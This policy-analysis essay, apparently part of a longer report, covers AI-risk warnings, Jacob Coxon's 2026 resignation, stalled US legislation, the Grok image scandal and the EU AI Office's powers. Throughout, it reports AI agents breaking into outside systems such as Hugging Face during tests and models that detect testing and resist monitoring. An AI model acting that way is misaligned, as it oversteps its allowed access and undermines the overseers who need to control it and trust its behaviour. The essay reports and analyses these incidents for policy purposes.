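### Whether openness protects the companies

Reporters cannot reveal what a chief executive has already said in public. Altman and Musk gave their warnings in 2014 and 2015, and for years no legislature passed a binding rule on catastrophic risk in response. This is weak evidence that openness makes exposure less effective, since AI systems in 2015 could do very little and a law against them would have looked absurd. Cigarettes are a better comparison. Once packets carried a health warning, the companies could argue that smokers had accepted the risk.

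AI developers could try the same argument against a customer who had read their warnings. They could hardly use it against Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, or against the public, who cannot opt out of a cyberattack on a hospital the way a smoker can give up cigarettes. Public admissions therefore protect AI companies less than packet warnings protected cigarette makers.

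Public admissions also give plaintiffs evidence much sooner than internal papers do. Brown and Williamson's 1963 memo on nicotine stayed secret for 31 years, but the nonprofits could quote Anthropic's filing within two days.

Openness probably does more to protect the companies from scandal than from lawsuits, because voters pay more attention to surprises than to familiar warnings. But the companies have been most open about general and distant dangers. A leak about one of the incidents that Bonta says OpenAI reported only to the state could still be news, because a dated record of an agent escaping human control while managers kept quiet is a much stronger statement than "AI might escape human control."

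The warnings may be marketing, which would weaken them as evidence. Saying that a product could end the world suggests to customers and investors that it is very powerful. Altman's remark about great companies is a reason to suspect this motive. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter* makes a related charge, that AI companies warn about cyberattacks while fighting to weaken or block safeguards. In its lawsuit, the group nevertheless takes the companies at their word about the danger. The two positions are compatible, since a company can believe its own warning and still lobby against a law that would cost it money.

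The marketing explanation does not fit all the evidence. Musk's remark in 2014 and Altman's blog post of February 2015, which called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, came before the two men founded OpenAI that December, so they had no OpenAI model to sell. Anthropic's warning of uninsurable harm appears in an S-1, where misleading statements can make a company liable to investors, and such a warning is an odd way to promote shares. It may reflect legal caution more than alarm, though, since companies list risks in these filings partly to protect themselves from later suits. Daniel Kokotajlo gave a similar warning after risking his OpenAI equity to be free to do so. Commercial motives may explain how often executives repeat the warnings, but they do less to explain why people with nothing to sell agree.

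The defendants would also find it awkward to call their warnings exaggerated, because investors and customers could then say the companies had misled them. The defendants would be safer arguing that the warnings describe what future systems might do without proper safeguards, and that the companies are building those safeguards. The case would then depend on how well the safeguards work, and the plaintiffs would have good reason to demand the companies' test results and incident logs.

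## Jacob Coxon's resignation and the response in Congress

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic, saying that AI companies were risking everyone's lives. His post had more than 100 million views within about a day, and dozens of members of Congress were soon calling for action. Three weeks later, six technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump, and a Republican senator blocked a bill that would have made safety standards mandatory. Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models by early December. Coxon reached a far larger audience than the signatories of the 2024 right-to-warn letter, but he had little more evidence to show than they did.

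### The resignation

Coxon wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than any person.) He said AI developers believed their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and were not saying so as a marketing stunt. He expected that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power and resources.

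Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for just four months, according to *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026). The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) gives three years, which is almost certainly wrong. The Associated Press story beneath it gives three years for his research at Anthropic and OpenAI together. He had seen two rival companies from the inside, but had little time to watch how Anthropic made decisions.

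Anthropic's staff must stay six months before their equity vests, so Coxon left with none. He told Axios that he had nothing to gain by raising the company's valuation. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but his post attacked both companies, so he was hardly promoting his investment.

The Associated Press wrote that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, while Mills reported over 115 million views by the next evening. One person can account for several views, so the number of readers was probably lower than the number of views.

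Some of Coxon's colleagues agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Another Anthropic employee, Samuel Marks, wrote that developers believed AI could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years (Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Current and former OpenAI employees spoke out in the same week.

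In 2024, four then-current OpenAI employees signed the right-to-warn letter anonymously. Hubinger and Marks used their names while still working for the company they were discussing. Their openness makes it hard to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee, and it is good evidence that the fear is sincere. It is weaker evidence that the fear is correct, since people who work together and read the same research can make the same mistake.

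### What Coxon could show

In the Axios interview, Coxon said he was alarmed because AI models were becoming harder to monitor and could now detect when people were testing them. He also cited the summer's hacking incidents. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race might later "skip steps in the oversight process". He also thought that fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive and helped justify pushing ahead.

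These careful statements make Coxon a more believable witness, but they also left reporters with nothing to investigate. The harm lay in the future, so there was no identifiable victim. Coxon released no company records, so there was no damning internal document. Anthropic was hardly hiding the danger either. The prospectus for its planned share sale, leaked later that month, warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

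Standing authority was partly present, but only because of the states. California could enforce SB 53, and its Attorney General was already investigating OpenAI. In June, Trump had signed an executive order that let developers give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release, an arrangement that AFP's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026) describes as voluntary. No federal agency could require a company to test a model for catastrophic risks or to withhold it. Trump maintained that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. Prosecutors can charge crimes and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue deception, but neither power covers a company that openly builds something dangerous.

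Readers could only partly grasp the harm, because Coxon, like the right-to-warn signatories, did not explain how an AI model would cause human extinction. He made the harm easier to grasp than they had by mentioning systems that could hack anything, since readers had heard two months earlier about AI agents breaking into Hugging Face.

Coxon's resignation gets the same four ratings as the right-to-warn letter, so the four conditions cannot explain why it attracted so much more attention. Timing is a better explanation. In June 2024 loss of control was hypothetical, but by September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' systems. People who had read about those incidents had some reason to take a frightening prediction seriously.

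A more damaging exposure came on September 29, when the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu recounts. If OpenAI has those warnings in writing, they may be AI's closest equivalent so far to the tobacco papers, because they concern a danger that later did harm. The report appeared while Sam Altman was on stage presenting new products and the heads of other AI companies were at the White House.

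### The first week in Congress

On September 9, the day after the post, Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session of Congress on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont said he would soon introduce a bill to pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence. By September 11, dozens of members, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action.

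Members of Congress wanted different things. Representative Ted Lieu of California promoted his existing bill to require a "kill switch". Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wanted a bipartisan special committee on AI. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican and Lieu's partner on the bill, asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking". One senior Democrat told Axios anonymously, "I think he's wrong," and added that extreme predictions usually damaged the credibility of the people who made them.

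*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the negotiators differed over how far the bill should go. On September 14, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters account of the draft. The bill would give AI companies a duty of care, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. The power to block models would be much like the one Congress gave the FDA over new drugs in 1938.

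Republican leaders, however, opposed new regulation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in a television interview on September 13 that Congress should not "smother American innovation". The next day Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On September 15 Johnson said that the companies could regulate themselves and that the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. He added that he and Trump were summoning AI executives to the White House.

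Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked congressional leaders that week for a vote on their bill to evaluate AI systems. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes their letter, in which they based their case for the bill on "recent incidents of rogue AI agent swarms". Even when attention to Coxon was at its height, they relied on events that had already happened and that other lawmakers could check.

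### The bills

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Six proposals dealt most directly with the dangers Coxon described, and none had become law by early December.

| Proposal | What it would do | How far it had got |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal's evaluation bill, S. 2938 | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI and assess the risk of incidents such as loss of control | Introduced; sponsors asked for a vote in mid-September |
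| Frontier Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | Make large frontier developers publish safety frameworks that cover catastrophic risk; override state laws on AI development for three years | Introduced in the House |
| Lieu and Moran's kill-switch bill | Require powerful models to have an off switch that a person can use; let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns | Introduced in the House |
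| AI Safety Board bill, from Senators Mark Warner and Brian Schatz | Create a board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards and see models before release | Blocked in the Senate on September 29 |
| Bill under negotiation between Senators Ted Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar | Address catastrophic risks; the draft Reuters described appears to come from these talks | Still unreleased when the talks stalled in late September |
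| Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's bill | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | Announced in the week of the resignation |

The bills differ most in what a federal agency could do after finding a danger. The Frontier Act resembles SB 53, which relies on companies to write and publish their own safety plans. The act also addresses many of the same issues as the discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June. Hawley described the evaluation bill as adding "a little more process" to testing that the administration already did informally. The kill-switch bill and the Senate draft would let officials stop a model.

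Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that no proposal had enough support to move forward. Some safety advocates and Democrats disliked the Frontier Act because of its clause overriding state laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed both a light-touch approach and a weak federal standard that displaced state laws. In 1938 a long-pending bill helped because its sponsors had already spent four years settling such disputes. In September 2026 Congress had many draft provisions but had not yet negotiated a compromise on them.

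### The accord and the blocked bill

The executives came to the White House on September 29. After lunch with them, Trump and Johnson again argued that the industry could govern itself. When a reporter asked why anyone should trust technology leaders to do that, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people." Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance also preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

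Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence later that day. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. According to the accord, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

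- controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

The accord creates no legal duty and names nobody to enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". It does say that turning the steps into laws or regulations may eventually make sense. The arrangement is sensible on paper, and the outside auditor goes further than SB 53, which requires companies to describe their use of outside evaluators but not to hire any. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility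 for safety.

The accord could still matter in court. California's suit against OpenAI depends partly on a gap between the company's safety promises and its practice. If a company signed the accord and then told customers it had all four layers when it had three, a state attorney general would have a similar claim. But the wording is mostly about what companies "should" do, so a lawyer could argue that it promises nothing.

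Coxon's warning probably contributed to the accord, since Johnson announced the White House meeting a week after the resignation, but the summer's incidents did more to shape its contents. The companies agreed to ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, a commitment Mascellino connects to disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic alone had reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission. Coxon had complained about the race, which the accord does not commit anyone to slow.

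Warner tried to pass the AI Safety Board bill on the same day. It would have required frontier developers to adopt safety plans and give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release. It would also have required them to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. California's SB 53 already sets a shorter general deadline of 15 days.

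Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which avoids a recorded vote as long as no senator objects. Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, objected. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Cruz thought the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department. He preferred a role for "independent judges", wanted federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and described AI as an economic and ideological race with China.

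The bill did not yet have a number, and Warner can hardly have expected it to pass this way, but the request made Republicans state their objections in public. Schatz, the co-sponsor, asked whether companies heading for the largest share sales in history would put safety ahead of their valuations. He also told reporters that the Senate should come back before the election if AI caused a "catastrophic event", and otherwise take up the subject afterwards. So even a sponsor of the bill was willing to wait a few months to act on a warning, unless a disaster happened first.

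Cruz's own negotiations had stopped by then, and he and Klobuchar confirmed that their committee would not act before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Warner promised to keep pushing the AI safety bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Three weeks earlier, Trahan had argued that responsibility for AI safety belonged in the Commerce Department, where the public could see it, and should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

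### Public opinion and the midterm elections

Many Americans told pollsters that AI was dangerous long before Coxon resigned. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 adults in May 2023, 61% said that AI could threaten humanity's future and 22% disagreed. The Pew Research Center has asked more broadly whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in June 2025, when 10% were more excited.

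Given these results, Coxon probably did not tell the public something it had refused to believe, since a majority had already accepted the general idea three years earlier. But people can tell a pollster that AI might threaten humanity without having any picture of how it would happen or thinking about it again. Pew's question is even less specific, because someone who reports concern may be thinking of jobs, cheating at school or false news. Legislators would learn more from evidence of whether people care enough about the issue to base their vote on it.

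Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in the midterm elections on November 3 and will take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* describes AI as a newly prominent issue, but candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Voters can see each of these in their own households. Human extinction was not among the main themes, even though Coxon's post had drawn more than 100 million views only eight weeks earlier.

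The AI policy publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. However, campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, while groups that favoured safety rules did well. Politicians may conclude that supporting AI regulation is safe, which is a weaker lesson than concluding that opposing it loses elections. Gold (2026) had written in early October, in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*, that AI industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress despite their warm welcome at the White House.

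### Why Congress did not pass a law

Some lawmakers plainly thought Coxon's prediction had too little evidence behind it for Congress to act on, including the anonymous Democrat and Johnson, who called fears of AI wiping out humanity overstated. Their doubts explain why Coxon did not persuade everyone, but not why the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, whose sponsors pointed to real incidents, got no vote in September. Lawmakers who believed there was a danger did not necessarily support a law. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, rejected Trump's word "hoax" but still wanted rules to begin with the industry.

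Republican leaders' most frequent objection was competition with China, which they had raised before September. Fortune (2026) reported that in May, Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier version of the order on government access to models because he did not want to hinder the American lead. Cooperation might have reduced that fear, but in early October Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026)). Still, the argument is stronger against a moratorium than against Warner's bill. Under Trump's own order, companies could show the government their models up to 30 days before release. Warner's bill would have required at least 45 days, but a developer could start that period while finishing other work, so the larger disagreement was over whether the government could require access.

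The case for blaming industry lobbying is mixed. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes an industry urgently warning about harm while Trump and Congress held back. But companies often support regulation in general while resisting a particular bill, and the executives signed an accord that required less of them than Warner's bill would have. Balles and colleagues' research on the House suggests that donors have less influence when the public is paying attention, but it relies on recorded votes, so it cannot detect influence over which bills reach the floor. None of this shows that the companies stopped a bill, and Trump and Johnson had their own reasons to oppose one.

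The calendar mattered, but less than it first seems. When Solender wrote on September 11, the House had four working days left before a six-week recess, too few for most legislatures to write a good law on frontier AI. But congressional leaders choose how to use their time, and Johnson planned to use some of it for a bill on data centres. Congress also returned after the election, when Cruz had said a committee could take up AI, but it had still not passed a safety law by early December. Leaders who want to act can still do so when the calendar is awkward, as in 1937, when Copeland introduced the bill on new drugs during a special session.

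Control of the agenda therefore explains the most. Johnson decided what the House voted on, a single senator could stop Warner's request, and Trump could veto anything that passed. Most Senate bills also need 60 votes, which neither party had alone. Party control is too simple an explanation, because Hawley, Luna, Moran and Obernolte are all Republicans, and Cruz and Thune were negotiating a bill. A few leaders opposed binding rules, and Coxon's large audience gave them no strong reason to change their minds before an election in which voters cared more about other things.

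The new Congress will test that explanation. Democratic leaders will control the agenda in both chambers from January, and several Democrats said in September that AI would be a priority for 2027. If they still cannot agree on a bill, the differences over state laws and a regulator's powers were a larger obstacle than Johnson. Any bill they pass will need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

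## Regulators with existing powers: the Grok image scandal and the European AI Office

Congress passed no law after Jacob Coxon's warning, but some European regulators already had power over frontier developers. The first big test of that power came in January 2026, when people used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and children in photographs. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted the social network X on January 5, and by January 15 X said it had changed how Grok worked there. Ofcom's existing powers let it act quickly at first, but in mid-October it was still investigating whether X had broken the law. The investigation had by then taken longer than Congress took to pass the 1938 drug law.

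### The Grok images

Grok has its own account on X, so people could publicly ask it to alter someone's photograph, and other users could see the result. It published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, according to figures from the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate cited in The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*.

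Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take steps to keep users from seeing it, and remove it quickly. Ofcom gave X until January 9 to describe how it was protecting British users, and opened a formal investigation on January 12 (Ofcom, 2026). It can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make advertisers and payment firms withdraw their services or internet providers block the site.

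Other authorities used the laws they already had. The European Commission announced an investigation into whether X had assessed the risks of adding Grok to its platform (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* describes the responses of India, France, Indonesia and Malaysia.

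| Authority | First formal step | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Investigation of X, January 12 | Online Safety Act |
| California's Attorney General | Investigation of xAI, January 14, then a letter demanding that it stop | State laws on consumer protection and sexual images |
| European Commission | Investigation of X, January 26 | Digital Services Act |
| Britain's data-protection regulator | Investigation of X and xAI, February 3 | Data-protection law |
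| India | Formal notice to X | Platforms' duty of due diligence |
| France | Criminal investigation | Criminal law |
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked access to Grok | Government control of internet access |

Many governments were acting at once, so nobody can say how much of X's change was due to Ofcom. But a company that could lose a tenth of its revenue has a strong reason to answer a regulator's letter by the deadline. By contrast, the families who wanted rules for companion chatbots waited almost a year for California to pass a law.

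Ofcom's authority also had a gap. The Online Safety Act covers content that users share with each other, so it applied to pictures that Grok posted on X. xAI also offers Grok as a separate service, where a person can make an image without showing it to another user. In February, Ofcom (2026) said that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images there, only whether xAI kept children away from pornography. Whether the law covered a picture could therefore depend on which version of Grok had produced it, much as the FDA's authority in 1937 had depended on the word "elixir". Data-protection law did not have this gap, so the data regulator could investigate xAI as well as X.

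### Fast openings and slow decisions

Ofcom sent X legally binding demands for information within about a week of opening the case, and warned in February that such investigations typically take months. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (Ofcom, 2026), last updated on October 14, lists the case as open. Ofcom had also found that some accounts could see pornography without proving their age, a problem unrelated to the original reports about Grok, and X fixed it when Ofcom raised it. By October 14 Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, but had not issued even a provisional finding that X broke the law. The investigation had then lasted 275 days. Congress took 257 days to respond to the elixir deaths with a new statute.

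The Commission may take longer still. It opened an earlier case against X under the Digital Services Act on December 18, 2023, and fined the company €120 million on December 5, 2025 (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). A regulator with power to punish has to gather evidence, show it to the company and consider the reply, or risk losing in court. These steps protect innocent companies, but they also delay the penalty until long after the public has stopped paying attention.

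Of these conditions, the Grok scandal lacked only a damning internal document, which wasn't needed to prove what the chatbot had done because the pictures were public. Several women spoke to reporters under their own names, anyone could understand the harm, and regulators had authority over images shared on X, though not over everything Grok made.

The scandal also seems to have led to new regulation. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed amendments to the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, largely to delay and simplify parts of it. The final version also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) dates the start of the ban to December 2, 2026, eleven months after the scandal. The ban matches the scandal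 so closely that Grok is the most likely reason for it. If so, European legislators responded to the scandal by adding the ban to a bill already under negotiation, as Congress did with its rules on new drugs in 1938.

On February 6, it became a crime in Britain to create or request such images. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes.

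### What the European AI Office can do

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises companies that provide *general-purpose AI models*, which can perform many different tasks. It has extra powers over the most advanced models, whose providers must assess and reduce *systemic risks*, meaning risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents among these risks. The rules also cover American companies that offer their models in Europe.

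The rules for these models have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers the office can use in sequence. The office can first demand documents and information. If these are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a violation or a serious systemic risk, it can order the company to reduce the danger, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. A company can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

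The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can be fined even if it has endangered no one. A lawyer told The Next Web that refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own".

The November 2025 amendments delayed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, until December 2027, and until August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. They did not delay the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, and they extended its oversight to AI systems that a company builds on its own model. However, models on the market before August 2025 have extra time to comply (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

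The AI Office therefore has a legal route to taking a frontier model off the market for being dangerous, which no American body has. This power is still weaker than the veto the FDA gained in 1938, because developers do not need permission before releasing a model.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Providers of models with systemic risk must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay and say what they are doing about them. The Act defines the term by results such as death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure, so it is unclear whether the term covers a case where an agent breaks into a database but does little damage.

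OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their agents' break-ins before announcing them, according to officials quoted by Euronext. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face but that companies may not have to report future incidents. In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on a newly discovered incident, "RubyGems", though the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). When the threshold for reporting is unclear, a company can talk to the regulator informally instead of filing a written report, as SB 53's definitions may have allowed in California.

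In late November 2025 the AI Office opened an online whistleblower tool for people who work with AI providers. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who can use it. They can report anonymously and in any official EU language. SB 53's new protections, by contrast, do not cover contractors.

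Legal protection came later than the tool. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered reports about the AI Act only since August 2, 2026. It bans retaliation against people who had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported, and if an employer treats them badly afterward, it has to show that it had another reason. In limited circumstances, such as imminent danger to the public, the directive also protects people who go to the press. It covers only violations of law, but the AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks, so a serious danger that managers ignore may well be a violation.

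The directive's main weakness is that it works through the national laws of EU countries, while many frontier researchers work in California. An OpenAI engineer in San Francisco can send the AI Office a report, but would probably have to rely on American law if the company then dismissed them. SB 53 protects reports to California's Attorney General or a federal authority, and the AI Office is neither. Anonymity may protect such an engineer better.

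### The response to the agent incidents

OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in 12 days before the AI Office's enforcement powers began. At that point the Office could only ask for information, so the condition that a regulator already has authority was partly met. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on August 26 that the Commission had taken its first regulatory step under the Act by sending requests to more than 30 AI companies.

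OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Euronews reporting cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, one of Coxon's main concerns (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On October 9 the AI Office's panel of outside scientists held a special meeting on loss of control.

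In early December the Commission was preparing to formally investigate both companies, possibly starting that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By December 6, 138 days had passed since OpenAI's announcement, whereas California had sued after 118 days.

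The AI Act exempts research, and the agents escaped during tests, so lawyers doubt that the Act covers the break-ins. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats this question as central to the case. The Commission could answer that the companies also sell advanced models in Europe, and that the break-ins show a failure to assess risks properly. That argument is reasonable but untested. The FDA lost its tobacco rule because it lacked the authority, and the Commission could lose for the same reason if judges read the exemption broadly.

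Yet the exemption covers the period when a developer knows least about what a new model will do. If it applies even to tests that damage other people's computers, Europe's most detailed AI law will not cover the kind of accident that has so far done the most to make loss of control believable.

### Who can act in the United States

No single American body has powers like the AI Office's. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department, has the most relevant expertise, but it tests models by agreement with developers and cannot compel them to cooperate.

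The Federal Trade Commission has legal power but no mandate to judge whether a frontier model is safe. It can demand records and sue over deceptive or unfair practices, but it usually needs a specific rule, statute or earlier order before it can seek a fine. Congress gave it a clearer task on sexual images, which is to enforce the Take It Down Act of 2025. The act requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request, but this duty began only in May 2026, four months after the Grok scandal.

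State attorneys general have been the most active, as California's suit against OpenAI shows. Their powers are broad, though they usually have to persuade a judge before they can make a company pay or change anything.

Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports from developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It goes somewhat further than SB 53. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature's original version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk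 of critical harm, but the final law does not.

Illinois has also adopted a framework inspired by SB 53, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

| Body | Can it demand information? | Can it fine a developer? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No, developers cooperate voluntarily | No | No |
| Federal Trade Commission | Yes | In some cases, mainly for breaking a rule or an earlier order | Only through a court, if it proves deception or unfairness |
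| State attorneys general | Yes, by subpoena | Through a court | Only through a court |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | It receives the reports that SB 53 requires | No, the Attorney General sues | No |
| New York's new AI office | It will receive reports from 2027 | Mainly through the Attorney General | No |
| European AI Office, for comparison | Yes | Yes, through the Commission | It can order a model off the EU market, but has no veto before release |

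If an American official learned that a developer was about to release a dangerous model, the official could ask the company to wait or ask a judge to order a delay. The judge would need a legal basis for the order, and often the official could not point to a law that the release would clearly break.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

The states hold much of the power listed in that table, and some Republicans in Washington want to reduce it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also put some states' federal broadband money at risk. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the states' rules stayed in force unless a court blocked them or Congress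 overrode them.

The most serious attempt in 2026 was Obernolte and Trahan's proposal to override some state laws for three years. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called their June draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed it. Congress had not passed an override by early December.

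People who want one national standard have a fair point, since a developer that must satisfy 50 legislatures may spend more on lawyers than on safety. If Congress replaced the state laws with a federal regulator that could inspect models and delay them, officials would have more standing authority. But if it replaced those laws with only voluntary federal testing, officials would have less power than they had in 2026, at least over how developers build and test their models.

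### Staff and technical skill

The AI Office needs enough staff to use its legal powers. In July 2026 a Commission official said that it had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission wanted 38 more staff. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) described these as a new team, but Soares had reported a day earlier that the posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. The campaign group Pour Demain thinks supervising general-purpose models alone will require at least 160 people by 2030.

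These numbers are small for an office that sent requests to more than 30 companies in its first month of enforcement, and smaller than the number of people the FDA assigned to the search for a single medicine in 1937. An AI regulator's staff do different work, because they have to judge whether a company's answers about its models are true. In a November open letter, Pour Demain and other groups complained that the most demanding duties in the AI Act rely on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

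The objection is weaker than it looks from the headcount, though. Most of the AI safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The AI Office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts. The European Commission's list of members includes Hjalmar Wijk, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Jacob Hilton, who signed the right-to-warn letter.

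That investigation also suggests that access can matter more than the number of investigators. Its three investigators revealed a great deal after six days at OpenAI, but only because the company had invited them. The Commission spent months seeking access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, before Anthropic agreed in June. Since August the Commission has been able to demand such access and fine a company that refuses, so its few specialists can now do work that used to require a company's invitation.

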